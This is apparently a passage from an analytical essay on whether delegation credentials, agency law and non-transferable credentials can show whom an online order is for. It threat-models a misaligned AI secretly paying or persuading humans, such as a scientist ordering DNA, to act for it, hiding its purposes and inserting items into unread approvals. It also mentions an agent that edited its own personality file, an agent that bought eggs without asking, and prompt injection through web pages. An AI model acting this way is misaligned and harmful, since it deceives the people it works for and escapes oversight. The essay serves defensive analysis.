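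Work on a standard has begun. A working draft circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, sets out how to use OAuth and related tools to describe an agent's task, its limits and its chain of delegation.

Otsuka and colleagues think that more engineering alone will not close the gaps they identify. This seems too pessimistic for chains of permissions. In the table above, the firm has to check three signatures and compare three sets of limits, and the main obstacle appears to be getting everyone to use the same format. But their list of gaps also includes verifying an agent's intent, and it is hard to see what the firm would compare to do that.

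### What a shopper signs

Delegation credentials have come closest to everyday use in payments. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, announced that it would write specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and a Mastercard framework called Verifiable Intent. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among AP2's principles and discusses how a merchant can be sure that an agent's request reflects what the user truly wants.

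The signed record is called a mandate, and AP2's *Agent Authorization* sets out how to make one. The agent writes the content. The user then sees it and approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional software with no language model. Approval produces a signed mandate, which the agent keeps until a merchant or payment company asks for it.

Either the user signs with a digital credential, perhaps one for a payment card, or the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key after the user has approved the content on the company's screen. A merchant who accepts the company's signature is relying on the company's word that the user agreed. AP2 requires the company to keep its key inaccessible to the agent, since an agent that could use the key could approve its own purchases.

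If the user is present for the purchase, she approves the exact basket. In the specification's example, the screen shows one adult Holland Lop rabbit at $150. If she won't be present, she approves an "open" mandate, which is a set of conditions. When the agent finds something that meets them, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates.

The documentation works through an open mandate for a pair of shoes. These are its main contents:

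- one pair of SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold trainers, women's size 9
- one permitted shop
- the public key of the agent that may use the mandate
- the time of signing, and an expiry time one hour later

Nineteen seconds after the open mandate, the agent signs a closed one containing the hash of the shop's signed order, which is for $199. A separate payment mandate can limit the amount, the payee, the card and the date. The key that signed the open mandate is labeled "agent-provider-key-1", so the signature in this example appears to be the company's, not the shopper's.

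All of this is useful in a dispute. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the shop to check that the order meets every condition and to return a signed receipt. If the agent had bought size 8, anyone comparing the two mandates could see the mistake. But the conditions AP2 defines are about items, shops, payees, amounts, payment methods and dates. Developers can add new types, but none of the existing ones covers why the shopper wants the shoes or whose idea it was to buy them. AP2 therefore uses "intent" narrowly, to mean the purchase conditions that somebody approved.

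AP2 also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later versions. To stop an agent from buying several things with one permission, it forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, although AP2 elsewhere treats agents as potential attackers, so payment companies would be wise to keep their own count of purchases made under each mandate.

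### Adding a purpose, or leaving out the name

ChainIT's protocol does record the permitted purpose of a grant to an agent, along with the person or organisation that gave the authority, the permitted payees and types of transaction, the spending limits, the period, and whether the agent may delegate further. The agent can act alone within these limits. To pay someone new or exceed the spending limits, it needs a person with the authority to do so to approve that exact transaction using biometrics. The approval is tied to a hash of the payment details, so changing the destination account afterwards invalidates it.

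Blackburn and colleagues run the company that sells the system, and their paper describes a design, so it is not evidence of how well the system works in practice. A payment system can compare a payee with a list or an amount with a ceiling, but to check a purpose entry such as "vaccine research", it would need to know what the buyer will do with the DNA. The same fragment at the same price might suit several very different projects. South and colleagues similarly allow a delegation token to carry a summary of the agent's goal, mainly so that a website can direct the agent to the right page.

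Adler and colleagues suggest backing an agent with a personhood credential, which records less than a delegation credential. The agent can show that a real person is behind it without revealing who. Combined with the pseudonyms described earlier, this would let a forum count agents by owner. If the holder of key 7 sent fifty agents, each would have to show the number 13, and the forum could admit only two of them or ban them all at once. South and colleagues see the two kinds of credential as complementary, because together they could let a space reserved for humans admit agents that act for verified people.

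Without a delegation record, though, the forum's operators would not know what the person had allowed the agent to do. World's work with Okta and Vercel is meant to partly solve this problem.

| Design | Who gives the permission | What it can limit | What it records about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The person, who signs it | Resources, tasks and time | Optionally, a summary of the agent's goal |
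| AP2, shopper present | The shopper, though the agent's supplier may sign | One exact purchase | No defined field |
| AP2, shopper absent | The same, after which the agent signs the final order | Items, shops, payees, amounts and dates | No defined field |
| Blackburn and colleagues | A person or organisation with authority | Payees, types of payment, amounts and time | A permitted purpose |
| Agent backed by a personhood credential | An anonymous person | The number of agents per person, if the service counts them | Nothing |

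### What the DNA firm can conclude

Suppose the scientist's agent places its $240 order and every check succeeds. The firm can conclude that someone with access to her private key authorised this agent to place orders of this kind, and that the order was within the limits when the firm checked. If the agent's supplier signed for her, as AP2 allows, the firm has the supplier's assurance that she approved.

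A mandate would have helped when OpenAI's agent bought eggs without asking the customer. The shop would have either had evidence of the customer's approval or noticed that the evidence was missing.

The firm can't conclude that the scientist understood what she approved. AP2 describes its records as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, and people approve many things they have seen but not read. A good trusted surface helps by showing the item and price in plain words. It helps less with an open mandate that has many conditions, because the shopper would have to imagine every purchase that might meet them.

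The firm also cannot tell whether the order was the shopper's idea. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate even in normal use. The shopper asks for shoes, the agent writes down what it thinks she means, and she confirms it. If the agent had instead suggested the shoes and persuaded her to buy them, the mandate would have the same contents and the same signature. Usually this would be no more sinister than advertising, but the firm cannot learn what led to the purchase from the signature, which is evidence only that she consented to it.

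Finally, the credential doesn't show that the agent will act in her interests. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that establishes an agent's identity can't guarantee its behaviour. Someone can also change the agent's behaviour without touching its credentials, by hiding instructions in a web page or message that it reads.

Rathbun shows how far an agent can drift from any description of it. Its personality came from a text file that the agent could edit. By the time of the attack, the file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator did not know when those lines had been added or changed. The operator was also switching models. A token describing the agent on its first day might have been accurate then but badly out of date by the time the agent encountered matplotlib.

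### A record that runs one way

In each of these designs, a person or an organisation passes authority to an agent. In the three-token design, the human signs the delegation. In AP2, a merchant trusts the agent's signature only because the user or the agent's supplier has endorsed its key. Blackburn and colleagues state the principle: "An agent is a subject of authority, not a source of it."

There are good reasons for this. An agent that could issue its own authority could spend anyone's money, and the record is meant to lead back to somebody with legal standing, which an AI doesn't have. But it leaves no way to describe the scientist when she works for an AI, because none of the formats has a field for an AI that directs a human. An AI could technically use its own key to sign a statement that it had hired her, but no step in the purchase requires such a statement.

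The credentials the firm receives depend on how she places the order. If the AI pays her to buy the DNA and she types the order herself, no delegation credential exists, because no agent is acting for her. The firm sees a verified customer buying something.

She could also let the AI's software place the order through her account. The firm would then ask for a delegation token, and she could give it a genuine one by registering the software as her agent, setting a limit of $300 and signing. The signatures would be valid, the order would be within the limit, and the log would be complete. Anyone who examined the record later would conclude that a scientist had told her software assistant to buy DNA, even though the AI had told her to arrange the purchase.

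## What it means to act for someone

Suppose the DNA firm added an "acting for" box to its order form and required customers to sign their answers. A scientist working secretly for an AI could lie, but there may be more than one true answer. The AI might have drafted the order, told her to send it and paid her, and she might have agreed because she hoped the research would save lives. Some of those facts suggest that the order was the AI's, and others that it was hers.

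### Who performs, composes, directs and benefits

Thomas Hobbes gave an account of acting for others in *Leviathan* (1651) to explain how a sovereign could act for a whole people. In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he calls the person who speaks or acts for another the actor, and the person who "owns" the action the author. The author has the right to do the thing and has permitted the actor to do it. If a steward sells a horse on his master's orders, the sale binds the master as if he had made it himself. If the steward only pretends to have orders, the sale binds the steward instead, "there being no author but himself".

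In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles. The animator produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the one whose position they state. Usually one person does all three. But when an interpreter translates a president's speech, the interpreter is the animator, a speechwriter may have been the author, and the president is the principal. Goffman's author differs from Hobbes's, since a speechwriter composes words without owning them. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* recounts that the anthropologist Paul Kockelman has suggested extending Goffman's idea from talk to all human action.

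For an online order, it helps to ask who performs, composes, directs and benefits from it. Directing someone means giving her instructions that she follows, which is different from giving her authority in Hobbes's sense. A blackmailer directs his victim without any right to, and someone who signs a power of attorney and goes on holiday gives authority without directing anything.

| Version of the order | Performs | Composes | Directs | Benefits |
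|---|---|---|---|---|
| For her employer | The scientist | The scientist | The head of the laboratory | The laboratory |
| Through her own agent | The agent | The agent | The scientist | The scientist |
| For pay, on an AI's instructions | The scientist | Perhaps the AI | The AI | The AI's goal, and the scientist through her fee |

Benefit is the least useful of the four, because the firm profits from all of these orders, but nobody would say the scientist was acting for the firm.

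### A representative and a hidden principal

Courts often have to decide whether one person acted for another. The usual American starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal and another person agree that the other person will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The law calls this other person an agent, but "representative" is clearer here because "agent" could also mean an AI agent.

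Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, illustrates the definition with a bicycle shop. Someone who agrees to repair customers' bikes by following the owner's handbook is the owner's representative, even if she is a volunteer, but someone who does the repairs in the alley, choosing her own hours and methods, is not, because the owner doesn't control the work. The law doesn't require payment, so a scientist who helps out of conviction can be a representative just as a paid one can.

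If the scientist buys DNA for a rival laboratory and the firm has no idea that she represents anyone, she is still acting for that laboratory from the start. The laboratory is then an "undisclosed" principal. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that the representative in such a case is liable as if she had made the contract for herself. The principal is bound as well, a rule that Rasmusen's *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2024) defends as efficient.

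An AI can't legally be the hidden principal, because a principal must be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. American law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Hobbes made a similar argument about bridges and hospitals. An overseer can act in a bridge's name, but "things inanimate cannot be authors", so the overseer's authority must come from the bridge's owners or governors. On this view, if a company runs the AI that pays the scientist, the company may be her principal. If nobody gave the AI its goal or the authority to hire her, she is the only author of the order.

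That may settle who has to pay for the DNA, but the firm wants to know who is directing the scientist. The scientist could have no legal principal and still take instructions from software constantly. An attestation of purpose would have to describe the facts of consent and control, and leave open whether the party in control could legally be a principal.

### Reasons, and shared plans

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer, "I didn't know I was doing that." In Anscombe's main example, a man pumps water into the tank of a house after someone has poisoned the supply to kill the people inside. The man is working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the household with the same arm movements. Suppose he knows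 about the poison but says he was only doing his usual job for his wages. He may deserve a good deal of blame, but Anscombe concludes that he fills the tank intentionally and does not intentionally poison anyone.

The paid scientist is in a similar position. She can say that she ordered the fragment because her client wanted it, and that she does what the client wants because she needs the money. Her reasons don't include the AI's goal, so she takes its direction without sharing that goal. A scientist who helps from conviction shares the goal, would give it as her reason, and may not need much direction. "Purpose" covers both direction and goals, so a form with a single box for it would not distinguish between them.

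Anscombe rejected the idea that a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house can determine what he intends by telling himself that he only means to earn a living. The same objection applies to a signed statement of purpose.

Michael Bratman's essay *Shared Intention* (1993) sets out what it takes for two people to intend something together. Each must intend that they do it, and that they do it because of both their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one insists on red all over and the other on blue, their plans don't fit. Their reasons can differ, though, since one may want a new colour and the other may want to get rid of mildew.

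People disagree about whether an AI has intentions in the full human sense. If making plans and adjusting them to a partner's is enough, a scientist and an AI could share an intention to get the DNA to a certain address, even if she is doing it for money and the AI has a different goal. But if the AI has hidden what will happen to the DNA afterwards, they share only the intention to deliver it.

### If the instructions had been different

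One way to tell who is directing the scientist is to ask what she would have done if the instructions had been different. Suppose the AI told her to order fragment A. If she would instead have ordered fragment B or cancelled the order, whichever the AI told her to do, then she is acting under its direction. If she would have ordered A regardless, she probably isn't.

The test needs to change the instructions rather than remove them. Suppose the head of her laboratory was about to ask for fragment A too. She would have bought it that afternoon even without the AI's message, so asking whether she would have ordered it without the AI would wrongly suggest that the AI had no part in the order. Asking what she would have done if the AI had named B gives the right answer.

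On its own, however, this test covers too many people. A driver using satellite navigation turns left when instructed to and would have turned right if instructed to, but she isn't acting for the navigation system. She follows it because it gets her home, and she would switch it off if it directed her to a warehouse forty miles away. A paid courier would go to the warehouse for the fee, and a devoted follower would go because someone asked her to. The test therefore has to include some instructions that don't serve the person's own ends, apart from any reward for obeying.

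A definition of acting for someone also has to allow for refusals. The Restatement requires a representative to follow lawful instructions but not unlawful ones, and almost everyone would refuse some instructions. A scientist who would refuse to order a known pathogen can still be working for an AI in everything else. Let R be a set of instructions that the AI might have given her. She acts under its direction over R if she would have followed every instruction in R, and if R includes some that she would gain nothing from following except the reward. The larger R is, the more the AI can get her to do. A blackmailed scientist would also pass this test, so consent has to remain a separate condition.

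An attestation of purpose for the DNA order would then need to state at least the following:

- which act it covers
- whose instructions she is following in that act, and how far she would follow them
- whether she agreed to this freely
- what further end she has in view, if any
- that nobody else is directing her

The last item matters because the Restatement allows one representative to act for several principals in the same transaction, so a scientist could truthfully say "I am buying this for my laboratory" while also buying it for an AI. Since people change their minds, the whole statement would hold only at the moment she signed it.

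### Taking instructions from software

The job marketplace RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, is the best-documented case of software directing people who signed up for exactly that.

Far more people have signed up to work through RentAHuman than have worked. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, reported more than 590,000 sign-ups in March and about 5,500 completed jobs, a figure from co-founder Patricia Tani. That is roughly one job for every 107 sign-ups. By July the company claimed 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of completed jobs.

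Little of the work advertised in the listings seems to get done. Of the 303 jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those had no recorded worker. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and 531 were marked "cancelled". Neither study's data show what happened between the parties, so some work may have gone unrecorded. Still, the number of sign-ups is a poor basis for estimating how many people an AI could hire.

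Nobody knows how often a human was behind the hiring agent. After removing advertisements and other entries that were not jobs, YeckehZaare had 779 left. Of these, 676 were labeled as coming from a human requester, 72 from an agent or bot, and 31 from "other". Users or the platform chose the labels, which do not show who designed or controlled a job. The 72 agent or bot jobs came from only 20 names. Timing is somewhat better evidence, though only of automation. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted twenty jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds.

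Journalists looking into particular jobs have often found people behind the bots. In March the content creator Karim Alvarez returned a lobster to the sea and filmed it for a bot called Klawfman, which had promised $270. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that when Alvarez complained of not being paid, the bot's human "handlers" replied that they had sent the money. It adds that none of this was strictly automated. An agent called Adi offered the *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers $110 to take flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and sent ten messages in a day when Rogers hesitated. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* notes that the delivery was for an AI startup. Becher reports Rogers's impression that the founders of such startups were closely managing their supposedly autonomous bots.

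Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. Of the jobs in these accounts, this one comes closest to software acting on its own judgement. The agent directed the worker, who would presumably have brought lemonade if the agent had asked for it. The organisers in turn directed the agent, which would presumably not have ordered beer if they had told it to run a dry event. Direction can pass down a chain like this, and most of RentAHuman's business seems to consist of such chains, with a person at each end. Safety researchers worry about chains that start with an AI pursuing a goal of its own, but no job in these accounts clearly fits that description.

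A worker at the end of a chain of delegation can't see who started it. Suppose she takes a job from a requester labelled "human" that is really an AI. The AI directs her, because she follows the instructions it wrote. But she doesn't know this, so she is working for her client intentionally and for an AI unintentionally. If the firm's form asked whom she was acting for and she wrote "a human client", she would be wrong but not lying. A worker who knows the requester is an AI and takes the job anyway is a willing helper, but the AI directs her in the same way.

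Even a worker who knows who her client is may not know what the task is for. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent that has to learn someone's entire daily routine. It pays one person to check when the target leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside. Each of them could honestly describe a harmless errand. The purpose becomes clear only when the agent and whoever instructed it combine the answers.

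### Unread approvals and mixed motives

Suppose the scientist asks her AI assistant to plan a month of experiments. It returns a long list of purchases, and she clicks "approve" without reading it. Hobbes would probably count her as the author, since people who give authority without limits own everything their representative does with it. Anscombe's question gives a different result. If someone asks the scientist why she is buying a certain enzyme, she will say she didn't know she was, so she did not buy it intentionally, even though she intentionally approved the plan.

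The changed-instructions test shows how she and the assistant divided the work. If she had asked for different experiments, the assistant would have drawn up a different list, so she sets the overall direction. If the list had included a different enzyme, she would have approved that too, so the assistant decides the details. This works well with a faithful assistant, but a misaligned one could include an item that serves only its own goal. Her approval would be genuine, but she would be helping the AI without knowing it.

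Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven jobs posted by an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently from inside a programmer's code editor. They suspect a programmer might not notice an assistant hiring people.

Mixed motives are easier to deal with if each act is judged separately. Suppose the scientist needs fragment A for her own work, and an AI has asked her to send it whatever is left over. She would still have bought A if the AI had asked for leftovers of fragment B instead, so she is buying A for herself. She posts the leftovers for the AI. If she buys twice as much as she needs because the AI asked her to, half the order is for the AI.

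Sometimes her motives can't be separated. She might be unwilling to help for the money alone, or out of sympathy alone, but willing to help for both. The Restatement has a rule for a similar situation, although it only decides when an employer must pay for harm that an employee causes. An employee acts outside her job only if she does not intend her course of conduct to serve "any purpose of the employer". By that standard, a driver who volunteers for a delivery because her friend lives next door is still doing her employer's work. Applied to the DNA order, the rule would count an order as the AI's if she meant any part of it to serve the AI. A cautious firm might like that, though the rule would also cover purchases she would have made anyway. Her mixed motives do not make it unclear whose instructions she follows. If the AI names B and she orders B, the AI is directing her, whatever her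 reasons for obeying.

### The convinced volunteer

The remaining case is the scientist whom an AI has persuaded, over months of conversation, that a certain line of research must go ahead. She now orders DNA for it without being paid.

She might still depend on the AI. She would order a different fragment if it named one, and she would stop if it told her to. She believes in the goal but lets the AI decide how to reach it. By the test, she acts under the AI's direction. She meets the Restatement's definition as well as any volunteer in the bicycle shop, except that the AI lacks legal standing.

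Or she might have outgrown it. She chose the fragment herself. If the AI told her to stop, she would argue and carry on, and if somebody deleted the AI, she would finish the work alone.

In that case the order carries out her intention, since every reason she could give for it is one that she holds. But if the AI persuaded her precisely so that someone would place orders like this, the order carries out the AI's intention too. Both can be true because two parties can intend the same event. They may not even share the intention in Bratman's sense, if the AI never told her why it was trying to persuade her. Better detection would not reduce these to a single answer, since even someone who could read her mind and the AI's complete records would find both intentions.

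Persuading her to adopt a goal does not by itself make the AI her principal. Teachers, fundraisers and election candidates all try to give other people goals, and if persuasion were enough to make someone a principal, hardly anybody would act for themselves. A donor who responds to an appeal is giving her own money for her own reasons.

Deception might be a reason to treat her differently. One could ask whether she would keep the goal after learning how and why the AI had led her to it. Similarly, Hobbes holds that people who have lost their reason become the authors of what a guardian did for them only if they recover and judge it reasonable. But a sincere convert might learn everything and not change her mind. She would then be acting for herself, and the AI would be part of how she came to her belief, as a teacher might be.

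A good reply to all this is that the firm should ask about direction rather than intention. Courts regularly do this from evidence. In a 2009 Nebraska case included in Open Casebook, Frank Koricic had signed his mother's papers when she entered a nursing home. For about ten years he had signed medical documents for her, after explaining them and finding out what she wanted. The state's Supreme Court treated the existence of an agency relationship as a question of fact, which the parties' words and conduct could establish whatever they called their arrangement. Without needing a theory of whose intention each signature expressed, it held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission but not an optional agreement to take disputes to arbitration.

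The JURIST commentary recommends the same approach to RentAHuman. It draws on the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a company that gradually replaced all its people with machines while its paperwork stayed the same. The lesson is to look for who or what is actually in control, regardless of the paperwork. For the scientist, the evidence might include messages, payments, reports she sent back, and a change of supplier on the day the AI asked for one.

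This reply deals with most of the hard cases, at least for an investigator with time and access to the messages. The paid worker, the worker who doesn't know her client is an AI, the woman with mixed motives and the convert who still takes instructions would all leave evidence that they were being directed. The convert who no longer needs instructions would leave none, because nobody is directing her. She could truthfully write "myself" in the firm's box and sign it, and the research the AI wanted would still go ahead.

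## Can any attestation bind a willing human?

A scientist who takes instructions from an AI can still write "myself" in the firm's "acting for" box. The firm would prefer an attestation she could produce when acting for herself but not when acting for an AI. The best candidates are designs that cryptographers have developed since the 1990s for a similar problem, stopping people from lending their credentials. But there is a short argument that none of these designs can distinguish a willing helper from anyone else.

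### The argument

1. A verifier can judge only the messages and measurements it receives.
2. A willing helper can supply everything that a person acting for herself would supply.
3. The verifier will therefore accept the two equally often.
4. So the attestation alone cannot show which of them the verifier has accepted.

The arithmetic behind the equal acceptance rates is simple. Call everything the firm receives during an order the record of that order. It might include signatures, card details and a video of the customer's face. The firm can use any rule it likes for accepting records, even one that sometimes tosses a coin. If a(r) is the chance that the rule accepts record r, then

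Pr(accept | helper) = Σ a(r) × Pr(r | helper)

Pr(accept | independent) = Σ a(r) × Pr(r | independent)

where each sum covers all possible records. If every record is as likely to come from a helper as from an independent customer, the two sums are equal. A cleverer rule has different values of a(r), but the same values appear in both sums.

This depends on three assumptions:

- The firm has no information apart from the record.
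- The helper is a real and eligible customer who will lie if the firm asks whom she is acting for.
- The AI wants something that an independent customer might order in the same way.

Helpers can occasionally give themselves away and still be accepted most of the time. Suppose they do so in 5% of orders and are otherwise indistinguishable from independent customers. A rule's acceptance rates for the two groups can then differ by at most five percentage points, so a rule that accepts 99% of independent customers' orders will accept at least 94% of helpers' orders.

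In the DNA example, any rule that accepts an order the scientist places for herself will accept the same order just as readily when an AI has paid or persuaded her to place it. If 100 of every million orders from real customers come from people secretly working for AIs, the proportion will still be 100 in a million among the orders the firm accepts after checking every credential and signature.

This argument is not specific to AI. It also applies if she is secretly buying for a rival laboratory, and companies have long faced that possibility.

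### When copying an honest customer is not enough

The easiest step to attack is the claim that a helper can supply everything an independent customer would, because sometimes she can't. If the AI needs a sequence from the list of known pathogens, the firm can refuse even a respectable customer. If the firm interviews buyers about their research, a helper with no training may fail. These checks limit what an AI can order and how many people can order it, but they don't stop a helper who is a working scientist from ordering an ordinary fragment.

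A more promising approach is to change what the firm sells. Suppose she says she needs fragment A for a particular experiment, and the firm offers her fragment B, which would work equally well. An independent customer would probably take it. A helper could also take it and pass the test, but the AI would not get fragment A. Tax authorities have long done something similar with industrial alcohol. Many countries exempt it from the duty on drinks as long as the manufacturer adds something that makes it undrinkable, so the authorities don't have to find out what the buyer intends to do with it.

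This does get around the argument, because it makes the buyer's purpose matter less without requiring the firm to discover it. But it works only if a suitable substitute exists and the firm understands the buyer's project well enough to suggest it. Money and computing power have no obvious substitute, because they are useful for almost anything.

A reliable lie detector, which nobody has, would also defeat the argument, because a helper could no longer pass by giving the answers an honest customer would. But it wouldn't catch the convert who no longer needs the AI's instructions.

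### Making a credential expensive to lend

Cryptographers have mostly tried to deter helpers by giving them something to lose. In *Pseudonym Systems*, Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues (1999) worried that people would buy an online subscription and share the credential with all their friends. Anonymous credentials make this tempting because the service doesn't know who is using them.

Their solution ties each credential to a master key that the holder already has good reason to protect, such as the one she uses to sign legal and financial documents. Anyone who can use one of her credentials has, in effect, her master key as well, so she can't share a subscription with a friend without also letting the friend sign contracts in her name.

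The protection comes from Alice's reluctance to share her master key. If she wants to help Bob enough to give him the key, Lysyanskaya and colleagues write, "We cannot prevent this attack." They define a user as any entity that holds a master key, such as a person, a group or a business. By that definition, an AI that Alice gave her key to would also count as a user.

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) calls this approach "PKI-assured non-transferability". PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the system of authorities that vouch for people's keys. Because not everybody has a valuable enough key, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed an alternative, "all-or-nothing" non-transferability. Each of the holder's secrets unlocks the others, so a friend who can use one of her credentials can use them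 all. The two methods can work together. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya describe the aim as discouraging people from sharing, and that is about what either method can achieve.

They discourage some people more than others. If a master key opens a bank account, the expected cost of lending it is the amount in the account multiplied by the holder's estimate of the chance that the borrower will take the money.

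| Helper | Money the key protects | Chance of theft, in her opinion | Expected cost of lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has savings and distrusts the AI | $5,000 | 10% | $500 |
| Has little money and distrusts the AI | $40 | 10% | $4 |
| Has savings and trusts the AI | $5,000 | 0.1% | $5 |
| Has savings and places the order herself | $5,000 | None, since she lends nothing | $0 |

The design works on the woman in the first row, because $300 would not tempt her to lend her key. It hardly works on someone poor or on a believer. It also doesn't affect the woman who places the order herself, because the penalty is for giving away a key and she still has hers. The AI can therefore pay the woman in the first row to place the order instead of lending her key.

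Services also may not be able to use such designs often. In *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, a survey of anonymous credentials, Slamanig (2025) considers it rather hard in practice to ensure that anyone who shares a credential must also share a valuable secret.

Tying all of a person's credentials together also threatens her privacy. In *A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture*, Goodell and Aste (2019) argue that if she can prove that two of her credentials belong to the same person, someone else can force her to prove it. They accept strong non-transferability for some purposes but see no need for it when people borrow library books or take a bus. All-or-nothing sharing also makes theft worse, since a thief who gets one credential gets the rest.

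### What "non-transferable" promises

Newer systems are still advertised as non-transferable. *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) proposes a way for people to register anonymously on a blockchain using existing digital certificates, such as the roughly 20 million that Koreans use for banking and government services. Bak lists non-transferability among eight security properties and proves it from standard assumptions.

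The proof concerns an attacker who tries to register with an honest holder's certificate. The attacker sees the public certificate and everything on the blockchain, but the holder signs nothing for the attacker and shares nothing private. To succeed, the attacker would have to forge the holder's signatures or get the system to accept a proof of something false, and the chance of doing either is negligible.

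Bak has proved that nobody can take the credential without the holder's help. This is useful, but "theft-resistant" would be a better name for it. Bak acknowledges that "No cryptographic mechanism can prevent a willing user from delegating their credential usage," and says this is true of all credential systems. Preventing voluntary sharing without giving up privacy remains an open problem. Smart cards that never release their keys are a partial solution.

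Bak also mentions some partial protections. A holder can share enough for a single registration without giving away the private key, so the recipient can't register anywhere else. This protects the holder, but it is a drawback for a verifier who wants to discourage sharing, because it makes small favours safe. Lysyanskaya and colleagues designed their system to rule out such favours. Another protection is that Korean law makes sharing such a certificate a crime, a deterrent that mathematics alone can't provide.

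Other designs rule out willing helpers by assumption. *LinkDID* (Song, 2025) describes a system with non-transferable anonymous credentials. Holders must prove that they have the right private key, and the analysis assumes that rational holders won't share their keys. Yet a footnote in the same paper mentions puppeteers, who typically pay people as little as $10 to pass identity checks for them. Those people may have been acting rationally, if what they gave up was worth less to them than $10.

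### Chips and faces

A phone or smart card can at least prevent copying by creating a private key inside a chip that never releases it. The holder can then let someone else use the key only by letting them use the device. This makes lending more awkward, since a device costs money, unlike a copy of a key. Slamanig describes hardware binding as a typical approach but not a panacea, because a holder can still lend the device to a relative or friend.

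The natural response is to check the holder's body as well. Slamanig describes one proposal for a hardware token that displays its owner's photograph and another for a credential that contains biometric data. The second now seems practical, but Slamanig thinks it works best at physical entrances and needs extra trust assumptions elsewhere. One likely reason is that the verifier owns the camera at an entrance, while people online usually use their own.

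If these problems were solved and every action required a perfect check that the right person was present, an AI that had bought or borrowed credentials would face a serious obstacle. If it wanted ten posts a day from each of the forty helpers' 120 accounts at a forum, the helpers would have to pass 1,200 checks a day, or 30 each. Anyone willing could do that, though they would probably want more money for it. An AI that needed a million posts a day would need far more people.

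For the DNA order, the check perversely interferes with only one of the five versions, the one in which the scientist has sensibly had her own AI agent place the order. She now has to come to her phone and show her face. The check doesn't interfere when an AI pays her to type the order herself, because she is already present.

The firm could go further and sell only over the counter. The scientist would bring her passport and smart card, a clerk would compare her face with the photograph, and she would leave with the DNA. Non-transferability would be perfect, because she would have lent her credentials to no one, but she could still post the DNA to whatever address the AI gave her.

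### Terrorist fraud

Researchers who design electronic door cards have a name for a similar kind of help. Some doors use a distance-bounding protocol to check that the card is nearby. The reader sends a series of random one-bit questions and times the answers. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If an answer arrives within 20 nanoseconds of the question being sent, the two signals have travelled at most six metres in total, so whatever answered is within three metres of the door.

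In "terrorist fraud", the card's legitimate owner is far away and helps an accomplice at the door pass as the owner. The owner wants to help only this once, without giving the accomplice the card's permanent key, which would let the accomplice come back at any time.

Designers can make that kind of limited help impossible. In a toy version of one well-known method, the card's permanent key is 1011. For each visit, the card and the reader agree on a fresh string, say 0110, and derive a second by flipping every digit where the key has a 1, which gives 1101. In each round the reader asks for the next digit of one string or the other, chosen at random. To be sure of answering in time, the accomplice needs both strings in advance. But anyone who has both can see that they differ in the first, third and fourth places, so the key must be 1011.

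This is the same idea as the master key of Lysyanskaya and colleagues, since the owner can't help a little without giving away everything. It also has the same limit. The usual definition of terrorist fraud leaves out an owner who hands over the permanent key, because no protocol could then tell the accomplice from the owner. It also doesn't cover an owner who opens a door with the card and holds the door for a friend, because the protocol is only meant to establish that the card was there.

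The scientist is like the owner who holds the door open. Terrorist fraud is a problem when the legitimate person is somewhere else, but the scientist is where the firm wants her to be.

### Votes without receipts

Vote selling is a pure case of the willing-helper problem, because the seller is a real, eligible voter who casts a valid ballot in person. Election officials count bought votes without trying to separate them from sincere ones.

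They interfere with the sale instead. A voting system is receipt-free if a voter can't prove to anyone else how she voted, even if she wants to. A seller can take the money, vote for somebody else, and then make the same report as a seller who kept her promise. Like the DNA firm, the buyer can judge only what he receives, so he can't tell whether he got the vote he paid for, and buying votes becomes a poor investment.

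Keeping each person's action secret seems the cleverest defence, because then the person recruiting helpers can't verify what they do either. It would be worth using against an AI wherever such secrecy is possible. If a forum voted by secret ballot, an AI could pay forty members to vote its way and never learn how many had done so.

But it fails if the buyer trusts the seller. A buyer doesn't need a receipt from his cousin if he has good reason to think she keeps her word. An AI that has persuaded someone is in a similar position, and may not need to offer money. Secret ballots don't, and shouldn't, stop people from voting for a candidate who persuaded them.

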